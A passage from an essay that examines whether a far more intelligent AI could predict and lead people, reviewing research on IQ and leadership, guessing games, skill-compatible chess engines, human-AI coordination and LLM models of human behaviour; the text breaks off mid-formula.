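If very intelligent people had serious trouble dealing with everyone else, some of the harm should show up outside management. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used four studies that followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth into adulthood. The outcomes included income, education, health, depression and sociability. In most cases, higher ability in youth either went with better outcomes in a roughly straight line or made almost no difference. Allowing the line to bend explained an additional 0.1% of the differences in outcomes on average. The paper found no level of ability beyond which more ability did harm or even stopped helping.

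Research on ordinary job performance suggests the same. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites a meta-analysis in which only 5–6% of studies found a curved relationship between cognitive ability and job performance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about that many would find a curve by chance even if none existed.

None of this directly contradicts the study of managers. A manager can be rich, healthy and sociable even if their staff would prefer someone easier to understand. Leadership might also be one of the few areas where being much more intelligent than others is a disadvantage, because it depends on how other people react. But these results make it unlikely that high intelligence is a large disadvantage in general, and they are a reason to want evidence from more than 171 managers before accepting that it is one in leadership.

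### Can we extend the curve to a superintelligence?

It is tempting to take the managers' curve, follow it down to the right and conclude that nobody would follow a superintelligence. The curve cannot support that conclusion. Researchers use a parabola because it is the simplest curve with a single peak, and near its peak almost any smooth curve looks like one:

f(x) ≈ f(p) − k(x − p)²

Here p is the position of the peak and k describes how sharply the curve bends there. The approximation leaves out terms in (x − p)³ and higher powers, which are tiny close to the peak but can outweigh the other terms far from it. We can therefore learn very little about the far end from data around the peak.

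For example, Simonton's third model and a parabola can have the same peak and bend equally sharply there. Beyond the peak, influence in Simonton's model shrinks towards zero, while the parabola keeps falling ever faster. A third curve could dip by a tenth of a point after an IQ of 120 and then stay level. The study has only about ten managers with IQs above 130, so it can hardly distinguish between these curves, yet they have very different implications for a leader far more intelligent than any human.

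The parabola also produces impossible ratings long before it reaches a superintelligence. A rough calculation from the published coefficients puts a leader's rating at zero, the bottom of the 0-to-4 scale, at an IQ somewhere between 180 and 190. At an IQ of 1,000, if such a score were meaningful, the rating would be several hundred points below zero.

The Wonderlic test can't measure an IQ above 160 by the researchers' conversion. That is the score for answering all 50 questions correctly, so a person and a far more intelligent AI would get the same result if both did so.

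The same caution applies to the more encouraging studies. A nearly straight line among Swedish chief executives doesn't show that the line rises indefinitely. Anyone who rejects the parabola as a guide to superintelligence can't then use the straight line, for the same reason.

Studies of human leaders can measure the harm from an intelligence gap only within the range where people differ. Within that range, the harm seems small and may not exist. If leadership broke down at a gap of 30 IQ points, or if people could not understand a leader more than one SD above them, we would expect very intelligent managers to do much worse than average ones, and there is little sign of that. A defender of the intelligence-gap argument can reply that leadership breaks down at a larger gap than any human leader has had. That could be true, but these studies provide no evidence for it.

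## Can a stronger mind predict a weaker one?

A stronger mind can usually predict a weaker one well enough to work with it, but only after learning how the weaker mind behaves. Much of the evidence comes from chess programs, which are further above ordinary players in skill than any manager is above their staff. Researchers can therefore use them to test such predictions across wider gaps in ability than studies of human leaders allow, although only within a game.

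### Two ways to predict someone

Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of theory of mind. According to simulation theory, the woman who wants the ditch cleared predicts what her neighbour will do by imagining that she has his beliefs and desires. She notices what she would then do and expects him to do the same. Because she uses her own mind to make the prediction, she needs to know very little psychology.

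The other account is called "theory-theory", because it is the theory that people have a theory of other people. On this account, she predicts what her neighbour will do from patterns she has learned, such as that people put off jobs whose benefits are months away, or that this man ignores leaflets. She can do this even if she never puts anything off herself. Most people probably use both methods, imagining themselves in someone's place and then correcting for how that person differs from them.

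A large gap in intelligence is a serious problem for simulation. When a grandmaster imagines himself in a beginner's place, he sees at once that a bishop will be lost in three moves, so he predicts that the beginner will move it. But the beginner doesn't see the threat and leaves the bishop where it is. The grandmaster could try to imagine playing badly, but there are many ways to do that, and to pick the right one he has to have learned which threats beginners tend to miss.

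Predicting a mind from learned regularities doesn't require being like it. A meteorologist has nothing in common with a storm but can still forecast it from patterns in observations. A more intelligent mind should be better at finding such patterns. It could also build a separate model of a human mind from records of what people do. Running that model resembles simulation, but it can work however different the machine is from the people it predicts, because the machine isn't relying on its own mind.

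So the claim that prediction gets worse as the gap grows is plausible mainly for a mind that predicts others by consulting itself.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A simple game shows how a stronger mind can mispredict weaker ones. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

A perfect reasoner might think as follows. The average can't be above 100, so two-thirds of it can't be above 66.7, and nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. If everyone realises this, the average can't be above 66.7 either, and two-thirds of it can't be above 44.4. After n rounds of this reasoning, the highest sensible number is

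100 × (2/3)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards 0. If all the players are perfect reasoners and know this about one another, they all pick 0.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play the game in four groups for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. Their average first guess was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody guessed 0, and only about 6% guessed below 10. A player who assumed the others were perfect reasoners would have guessed 0 and lost.

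Nagel explained the guesses by supposing that people start from 50, the middle of the range, and reason for only a step or two. Someone who takes one step expects the others to average 50 and picks two-thirds of that, or 33. A second step leads to 22, and a third to 15. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps. A player who knew this would have had a good chance of winning with a number in the low or middle twenties.

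The groups played three more rounds, and Nagel announced the average after each one. The guesses fell, but people did not start to reason more deeply. The most common choice was about two steps below the previous average, or 4/9 of it. Used as a forecast for the second round, that rule gives 17.6, 16.8, 14.6 and 16.2 from the four groups' first averages. The winning targets were 19.1, 13.5, 13.5 and 17.7. Even in the fourth round, the groups' averages were between about 3 and 17, so a guess of 0 was still too low.

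The player who picks 0 loses because of a false belief about the other players, not because of too much intelligence. One fact about how people reason would correct that belief. A superintelligence that had read Nagel's paper would have no reason to pick 0 when playing against a room full of people.

### The curse of knowledge

There is better evidence for a more ordinary failure, in which people who know something overestimate how obvious it is to others. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports that gave earnings only up to 1979. They then showed other students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added, and paid them for accurate estimates of the first group's average prediction. These students should have ignored the actual earnings, which the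 first group had not seen.

They could not ignore them completely. Their estimates tended to fall between the first group's prediction and the truth:

estimate = w × truth + (1 − w) × uninformed prediction.

A w of 0 means the estimator ignored the extra knowledge, and a w of 1 means the estimator assumed that everyone else had it too. Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $2 a share and the company earned $3. Someone with a w of 0.5 would estimate that the first group had predicted $2.50.

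Diamond Shamrock, one of the eight companies, shows how this can happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents and would probably cost less in 1980. This remark seems to predict the increase if the reader already knows that earnings rose by about 30 cents, but a reader who doesn't know may hardly notice it.

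Camerer and colleagues also asked people who had not seen the 1980 earnings to guess the first group's average prediction. Their guesses showed no such bias, so the task itself was not too hard. Telling informed people the right answer after each company did not help them. Their bias fell by about half when they traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active.

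This bias could support the intelligence-gap argument. The error equals w times the difference between what the informed person knows to be true and what the uninformed person would predict, so for a fixed w, it grows with that difference. A superintelligence would know far more than the residents about drainage and nearly everything else, so even with a modest w it could badly misjudge what they would find obvious.

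But the two groups in this experiment were students of similar ability, who differed only in what the researchers had told them. The bias concerns knowledge, and it may come from a human difficulty in setting knowledge aside. A machine has remedies that people lack. It can pass the question to another model that never received the extra information. If it knows its own w, it can also work backwards from its biased estimate:

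uninformed prediction = (estimate − w × truth) / (1 − w).

In the example above, that gives (2.50 − 1.50) / 0.5, or the correct $2. The people in the experiment did not learn to make this correction, but they had only eight companies to learn from. A developer could measure the bias over thousands of cases. The correction would be less reliable if w varied a lot from one subject to another, and it can't recover anything if w is 1.

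### What no mind can predict

Some of what people do is unpredictable, however intelligent the predictor is. A man may have promised on the phone last night to drive his sister to the airport on Saturday. If the AI has no evidence of the call, it can't deduce the promise. It can only allow for the chance that he has plans that day.

People do give away some of their private information. Camerer and colleagues mention bargaining experiments in which only one of the two bargainers knew how much money there was to divide. The informed bargainers could have made the same offer whatever the amount, but they offered more when there was more to share, so an attentive opponent could learn something about the amount from the offer. A superintelligence would presumably be better than we are at reading such clues, but it would still depend on people giving them.

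Chaos imposes another limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and grows at rate λ, then after time t it is

e × exp(λt).

A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens at

t = (1/λ) × ln(E/e).

In a chaotic system, the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements extend it little. If errors in a weather forecast grew tenfold every three days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only nine days. A more intelligent forecaster would do no better unless it found a way to measure more precisely or a feature of the system that isn't chaotic.

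Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how often that changes what a person decides. Plenty of human behaviour is regular enough to forecast anyway. For example, most people who agree to come at ten on Saturday will turn up at about ten.

Leading also doesn't require long forecasts. The AI doesn't need to know in March what the man will be doing on a Saturday in October. It can ask him the day before and, if he is busy, ask somebody else. Private information and chaos limit human leaders too.

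### A superhuman engine with a weak partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a very strong chess player depends on a much weaker one. The strong player was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers limited how far Leela could search, but it still played at a superhuman rating of about 3050. The weak player was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players. This version learned from the games of people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the site's players.

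A chess player rated 1,950 points below an opponent should score about one point in 75,000 games, according to the standard rating formula. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of players, but no manager in the leadership studies was nearly that far ahead of their staff.

The researchers used two team games. In the first, a strong player and a weak player share control of each side but can't consult each other, and a coin toss before each move decides which of them makes it. The second game is "hand and brain", which people also play for fun. The strong player, as the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player, as the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker partner, he often makes a choice that suits the partner instead of the best one.

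Leela, by contrast, plans as if a player like itself will make all the later moves. In effect, it predicts its partner by simulation. It may therefore start an attack that only precise play can finish, even though the next coin toss may give the move to the weaker Maia.

Hamade and colleagues built three agents that take the partner into account. The simplest, Tree, is Maia with the ability to search ahead. It explores future positions using Maia's predictions of players' moves, so its plans suit players like Maia.

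The second agent, the Expector, asks what will happen if Maia moves next. In the coin-toss game it considers a move m and the four equally likely ways in which the next two moves could fall to the strong (S) and weak (W) players, the first letter for the opponents' reply and the second for its own team's next move. It then picks the move with the highest average chance of winning:

¼ × [w(m, SS) + w(m, SW) + w(m, WS) + w(m, WW)].

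Leaving the opponents aside, suppose a sacrifice gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the strong player moves next and 40% if Maia does. A quiet move gives 72% if the strong player moves next and 68% if Maia does. The sacrifice averages 65% and the quiet move 70%, so the Expector plays the quiet move. A player that expected to make every move itself would sacrifice. In hand and brain, the Expector similarly picks the type of piece that gives the best average result over the moves Maia might make with it.

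The third agent, called Attuned, is Leela trained further on games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learns which positions tend to turn out well when Maia makes some of the moves, but has no explicit model of Maia.

Each agent led a team with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of points won by the agent's team, with a draw counting as half. A score above 50% means the agent led its team better than Leela led the other.

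| Leader of the team | Coin-toss game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The 12.5% is for the version of Attuned trained on the coin-toss game. The hand-and-brain version scored 4.5%.)

Leela is a clear example of an agent that is stronger at a task but worse at working with a weaker agent. It was much better at chess than all three agents, yet they were all better at playing with Maia. Tree lost nearly every ordinary game and still did better than Leela with a partner.

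The agents needed to be strong as well as to anticipate their partner. Being close to Maia's level or style would not have been enough, since Maia itself was a terrible team leader (last row of the table).

The Expector played slightly worse than the opposing Leela so that its partner, Maia, could play a good deal better. On average, each of the Expector's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Each of Maia's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for those of Leela's partner.

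These results measure more than cooperation, because the other team also had a Maia. An agent that can predict Maia can help its partner and also set traps for the opponents' weak player. A version of the Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57%. In hand and brain, Tree did not improve its partner's moves at all, and seems to have won by causing the other side to make mistakes. So the experiments are strong evidence that a superhuman player can predict a weak one, and somewhat weaker evidence that it can make the weak one play better.

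A leader also rarely has a perfect model of the people being led. The Expector had one, a copy of the program that chose its partner's moves. The researchers therefore paired it with 23 programs that each imitated a particular person, and gave it only a generic Maia of a similar rating as its model of each one. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela's teams with 18 of the 23.

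The Expector failed when its partner played very differently from the one it expected. The researchers weakened Stockfish, another top engine, until it played at about Maia's level, but its choices were unlike a human's. With this partner, an Expector that expected Maia scored only 44%, while one with the right model scored 55%. Using a bad model of the partner was thus worse than making no allowance for its weakness, even though the model was right about the partner's level.

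The experiments test whether a strong player can arrange things so that a weaker one does well, which a leader must be able to do. They don't test whether people would be willing to follow, because no people took part, and Maia has no feelings about its partner and can't get bored or refuse to play.

### Predicting human moves

The agents could anticipate Maia, but a leader of people needs a good model of people. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, was an early attempt to build one for chess. *Maia-2* (2024) explains that strong engines such as Stockfish and AlphaZero don't play in ways that people can easily understand or learn from. Maia instead learned from human games to predict the move a person would make, with a separate version for each skill level.

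*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared Maia with its successors on 884,049 positions from online games. The developers of Allie, one of those successors, had assembled the set, leaving out the first ten moves of each game, which programs can memorise, and moves made in a hurry.

| Program | Human moves predicted correctly | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million |
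| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million |

A score of 57% is far better than chance, since a typical position offers dozens of legal moves. No program could get close to 100%, because people with the same rating make different moves in the same position. It isn't clear how much higher the score could go.

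Monroe and colleagues used the same neural network design for two purposes. When they trained it on human games, it became the best predictor of human moves so far. When developers built it into the chess engine Leela, the engine gained more than 100 rating points, and versions of Leela with it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The design improved both strength and prediction, but each required its own training, and the stronger Leela did not learn to predict people as a by-product.

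In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, a chess program meant to play at its opponent's level. In many online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, it was on average 49 rating points away from an even match. By the standard formula, the stronger side in a game with that gap would score about 57%. Allie also learned when people stop to think and when they resign. This shows that a program can adjust its play to people across a wide range of ability, though giving an opponent an even game is different from leading them.

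### Human partners

Much of the research on AI working alongside people uses Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together in a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues turned it into a test of cooperation in 2019 and found that agents trained only with copies of themselves did worse with people than agents trained with a model learned from human play. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns to rely on its partner acting exactly as it would, which people don't do.

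One response is to train agents with many kinds of imperfect partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested this approach with 40 people and found that it helped agents work with both humans and other programs. Scores were generally lower with human partners than between programs, which the paper attributes to differences in how much experience the participants had with the game.

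Another experiment, reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), gives some reason for caution. Pairs of people got better at Overcooked from one round to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. Teams of one person and an AI performed the same throughout, even though the people began leaving more of the onions to the AI and delivering more of the dishes themselves. An agent can work reasonably well with a human partner from the first minute and still not build on what the two of them have just done together, which a leader would have to do for months.

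Three other recent studies come closer to testing leadership. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, which are longer than usual, to test whether agents could adapt to a person during play. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) placed one or two people in a kitchen with an agent designed to steer its team. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) asked 73 participants whether each agent had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. Those questions matter because people are unlikely to keep following a partner that infuriates them, even if it raises the score.

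*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had people play hand-and-brain chess with an AI and choose between the two roles during the game. No one seems to have published a test yet of whether Hamade's agents would beat Leela with human partners, although it would be fairly easy to run.

None of the Overcooked agents is vastly more intelligent than its human partner. These experiments show that an agent can be good at a task without being good at working with a human, even when the gap between them is modest. Nearly all the evidence on large gaps comes from chess, and nearly all of it uses programs as partners.

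### How cheaply can a machine learn to allow for weaker minds?

In chess, a stronger mind can predict a weaker one with very little computing power. Generating the games for Attuned took about ten hours and training it took three, using four graphics processors. The smallest version of Maia-3 has only 5 million parameters and predicts human moves better than GPT-3.5, an LLM with 175 billion parameters, which got 53.7% on the same test. But prediction does require a lot of data. The Maia programs learned from millions of recorded games, which existed only because people like playing chess online.

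Language models can learn to adapt to a weaker partner without being given a description of it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) adapted the coin-toss game to school arithmetic problems. A stronger model and a weaker one wrote each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which one continued, and the stronger model learned only from the correct solutions. At first, the stronger model wrote its calculations in a special notation that the weaker model did not use. Within 20 rounds of updates, its use of the notation fell from 99% to 0%, and it remained more accurate than its partner.

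*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did the same with competition mathematics and more modern training. The weaker partner was a copy of the model from before the training began. After ordinary training, the model kept 94.3% of its solo score when it had to alternate reasoning steps with the weaker copy. After training with the partner, it kept 99.8%. It also did about as well alone as the ordinary version, whereas chess engines had to give up a lot of strength to become good partners.

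That is encouraging, though the gap in ability between the models was small. Even the ordinary version lost only about 6% of its score by sharing the work. Jiao and colleagues also point out that a shared solution can succeed without the weaker model understanding the stronger one's reasoning, since the stronger model may just fix the weaker one's mistakes. With a wider gap, the weaker model may not be able to use the stronger one's help. *Tandem* (2026) used a different method, in which a large model guides a small one. Guidance raised the smallest model's accuracy from 59.9% to only 67.1%, while the large model scored 82.1% on its own.

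A model that isn't trained for compatibility can become harder for its partners to work with as it gets stronger. Jiao and colleagues mention that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved a set of puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. It had no reason to plan in a way anyone else could follow.

Leela can't detect that it lacks a model of its partner, and unless someone retrains it, it will play its ten-thousandth game with Maia the same way as its first. Unlike Leela, a superintelligence could presumably work out why its plans kept failing when people carried them out, and learn what it was missing. LLMs also learn from text that contains an enormous record of human behaviour. A system that could design better machines than any engineer could probably also learn whom a particular person listens to.

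A superintelligence could still mispredict people in situations it has no data on. Maia predicts people well in ordinary chess games because it was trained on millions of them. There is no data on how people respond to requests from a superintelligence, and they may not respond as they would to a human leader or a present-day chatbot. The Expector's 44% with the weakened Stockfish shows what can happen when a strong agent relies on the wrong model of a weak one. A superintelligence would have to correct its model while trying to lead its first followers, and it might lose their trust through early mistakes.

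## How well do current AI systems model people?

Current LLMs predict people fairly well in many settings, but the post-training that turns them into useful assistants often makes them worse at it. The chess engine Leela learned by playing against itself, whereas an LLM starts as a base model, trained to predict the next word of human writing. An LLM therefore has a model of people before it surpasses them at most things.

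Predicting text takes some knowledge of people, because what happens next in a text often depends on what somebody in it thinks or wants. Suppose a story says that a woman hid her brother's birthday present in the shed, and that he has just gone out there to fetch a spade. To guess the next sentence, it helps to know that he isn't expecting a present there and that she will be annoyed if he finds it. A model can learn this without a programmer supplying it, because similar situations recur in its training text and a model that learns the pattern makes fewer mistakes.

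The 2023 forum post *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) argues that a powerful enough LLM could be far better than any novelist or improvising actor at simulating a person with an IQ of around 100. The LLM's computing capacity limits how clever a character it can simulate, but doesn't prevent it from simulating an ordinary one. If that is right, LLMs should get better at modelling less intelligent people as they get stronger, whereas the intelligence-gap argument requires the opposite.

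Text is an incomplete record of people, though, because they write more about weddings and quarrels than about the chores they meant to do and didn't.

A good model of people might think as they do, with the same biases and lapses of memory, or it might only predict correctly what they will do. Of the two, leading people requires only the ability to predict them. But many studies test whether LLMs behave like people, because it is easy to give both the same task and compare their answers.

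### Theory-of-mind tests

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In one version, a man puts a chocolate bar in the cupboard and goes out, and his sister moves it to a drawer. The task is to predict where he will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the cupboard, because he doesn't know that she moved it, but very young children tend to say the drawer. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 got 93% of such tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old.

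*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three LLMs with people on a wider set of tests. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* summarises the results. People and LLMs both got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony but worse at spotting a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2-70B, a weaker model from Meta, seemed to match or beat people at spotting a faux pas. But it may just have tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer whenever there has been a faux pas.

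Critics doubted that high scores on such stories meant much. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that LLMs have failed when researchers made simple changes to the tests, so the models may have relied on shortcuts. If the drawer is made of glass, for example, the man can see the chocolate, but a model that has only learned the usual story will still predict that he looks in the cupboard. Another objection is that most tests measure what the survey calls "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict a character's behaviour from beliefs that the story supplies. A leader needs the "functional" kind, the ability to adapt to the people it deals with.

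*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested whether LLMs that recognise a belief can also use it. One of the tests, SimpleToM, has questions about a character's state of mind, what the character will do, and whether an action makes sense. For example, a story might say that the milk in a carton has gone sour and that a shopper has put the unopened carton in her basket. The questions would include whether she knows the milk is sour and whether she will pay for it or complain to the staff.

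Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 99.4% of the questions about states of mind right but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests a consistent mistake, which looks like the curse of knowledge. The model correctly answers that the shopper doesn't know about the milk, yet it predicts that she will complain, as if she had the information given to the model.

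Much of this failure was easy to repair. When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its score on behaviour rose to 63.2%. A little extra training on an answered question from the same group of stories raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered question, without training it, raised its score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging actions from 26.2% to 14.0%.

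The models also had trouble following states of mind that change over time. On a test with seven or eight possible answers per question, GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 13.0% right, about the same as guessing. Llama improved from 19.7% to 32.6% when the researchers showed it example questions with their answers. But the largest of the three models in the study has only about 20 billion parameters, so these failures may not occur in the strongest LLMs.

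Sohail and colleagues tested stronger models and had them play games instead of answering questions about stories. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee earns points by anticipating the employer. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how the employee would react to its own. People playing the employee earned about 27 points a round. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but it earned 27.8 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-5 earned 26.6 without that instruction. The last two scores did not differ significantly from people's.

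Higher scores didn't always come from better predictions. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own raised its earnings from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from becoming harder for the employer to predict.

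The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent. The simplest didn't try to predict the player's move, the second did, and the most sophisticated also took into account that the player might be predicting its move. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each opponent and did better than the human participants. A player who picks 0 in the guessing game fails to make this adjustment.

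These are good results for a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since surpassed. But the opponents were algorithms, and people behave less regularly. The games were also competitive, and working out how to beat someone isn't quite the same as working out what would make them want to help.

### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues described Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour with an LLM, in a 2024 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. The collection covers about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices, in tasks from gambling to memory tests. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than existing psychological models did, including those built for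 particular tasks.

Some critics deny that Centaur is a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score.

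These objections matter much less to a leader, who needs only correct predictions, than to a psychologist who wants to know how people think. The lack of a mechanism would matter to a leader if it made Centaur's predictions unreliable in new situations, where past patterns of behavior may not hold.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset, Psych-201, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that were new to Centaur, its predictions were an average of 0.28 standard deviations better than those of the LLM it was built from. The gain is modest, but it shows that what Centaur had learned about people carried over to other tasks. Those tasks were still psychology experiments, in which people follow instructions and usually have little at stake.

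A leader also has to predict particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than a thousand Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to an LLM and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers surveyed them again two weeks later and divided the LLM's accuracy by each person's consistency. The average score was 85%. For example, if a woman repeats 80% of her answers, a score of 85% means the LLM matches 68% of her answers (0.85 × 80%).

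This is impressive, but most survey questions ask for opinions, and someone who says neighbours should help one another may still not help when needed. Two hours is also a long interview. Binz and colleagues tested the cheaper and more common practice of giving an LLM a few facts about a person, such as age, gender, nationality and education. These facts made almost no difference to predictions of individual behaviour, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. They didn't help even in experiments on child development, where age should matter.

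One possible reason is that the LLM could already see the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which may have been more informative than age or nationality. The result therefore doesn't contradict Park's. It suggests that an AI leader would learn little about the man at number 12 from his date of birth, and would learn more by watching what he does or talking to him.

An LLM can also match people's average behavior but predict their individual choices badly. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes LLMs that made choices from experience, such as between options whose payoffs they had to learn by trying them. Their overall choice rates resembled people's, but the LLMs reached those rates by reacting much too strongly to the most recent outcomes.

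### Why larger models fit readers less well

The best-known sign that stronger LLMs become less like people comes from studies of reading. People read predictable words faster. Researchers measure how unpredictable a word is by its surprisal, which they calculate from the probability that an LLM gives the word after seeing the text before it:

surprisal = −log P(word | earlier words).

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the example sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". If a large LLM gave "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, and a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born gave it 1%, the word's surprisal would be 0.15 bits for the LLM and 6.6 bits for the reader. Predictions based on the LLM's surprisal would therefore underestimate how much the word slows the reader down.

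Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against reading times from 181 people who read stories and ten who read newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, even though the larger models were better at predicting the text. The larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names and other nouns.

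Oh and Linzen show that as language models get better at predicting the next word, they first get better and then worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) puts the turning point for most models at about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Developers trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 150,000 for each of those words.

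Newer studies have found the same result. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the models that best predict reading time resemble an old, simple technique that predicts a word from the few words just before it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that the decline persists in models whose developers carefully kept the test passages out of the training text, so earlier exposure to those passages doesn't explain it.

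The cause is less certain. Oh and Linzen blame the models' superhuman memory for both facts from training and earlier words in the text. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that giving models a more human-like memory for recent words made them worse at predicting reading times.

These studies don't show that a large LLM can't predict readers, because the researchers never asked one to. They used the LLM's own expectations as a stand-in for a reader's. This is simulation, the same method that misleads a grandmaster who uses it to predict a beginner. A system that needed to know where readers would slow down could learn from records of reading times, or run one of the small models that fit those times well. The smallest in Oh and Schuler's study has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

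### Do LLMs think people are too rational?

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions of people's choices by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other leading models of the time with a large set of real human decisions. The predictions were closer than the real decisions to expected value theory, in which people choose whatever pays most on average.

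For example, someone might choose between a bet that pays $10 with a probability of 60% and $2 otherwise, and one that pays $7 with a probability of 80% and $1 otherwise. Their expected values are

0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $2 = $6.80

0.8 × $7 + 0.2 × $1 = $5.80.

Somebody who follows the theory always takes the first bet. Some real people prefer the second because it gives them a better chance of winning the larger prize. An LLM that predicts that nearly everyone will take the first bet will be wrong about these people.

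This finding supports the intelligence-gap argument more directly than the reading studies do, because it concerns predictions. But Liu and colleagues also found that when people interpret other people's decisions, they assume those people are more rational than they really are, and the LLMs' interpretations closely matched theirs. The LLMs may have learned this mistake from us, and it doesn't stop human leaders from leading.

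Newer LLMs seem to be more rational in their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering consistently maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that the choices of leading reasoning models are close to those of a perfectly rational agent. These results show that the models behave less like people, but they don't show that the models expect people to be equally rational, because an agent can choose rationally and still know that many people won't.

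### What post-training does

The clearest evidence that LLMs lose some of their understanding of people comes from comparisons between base models and their post-trained versions. Binz and colleagues made many such comparisons on Psych-201. They looked at the probability p that a model gave to each response a person actually made, and scored the model by the average of

−ln p,

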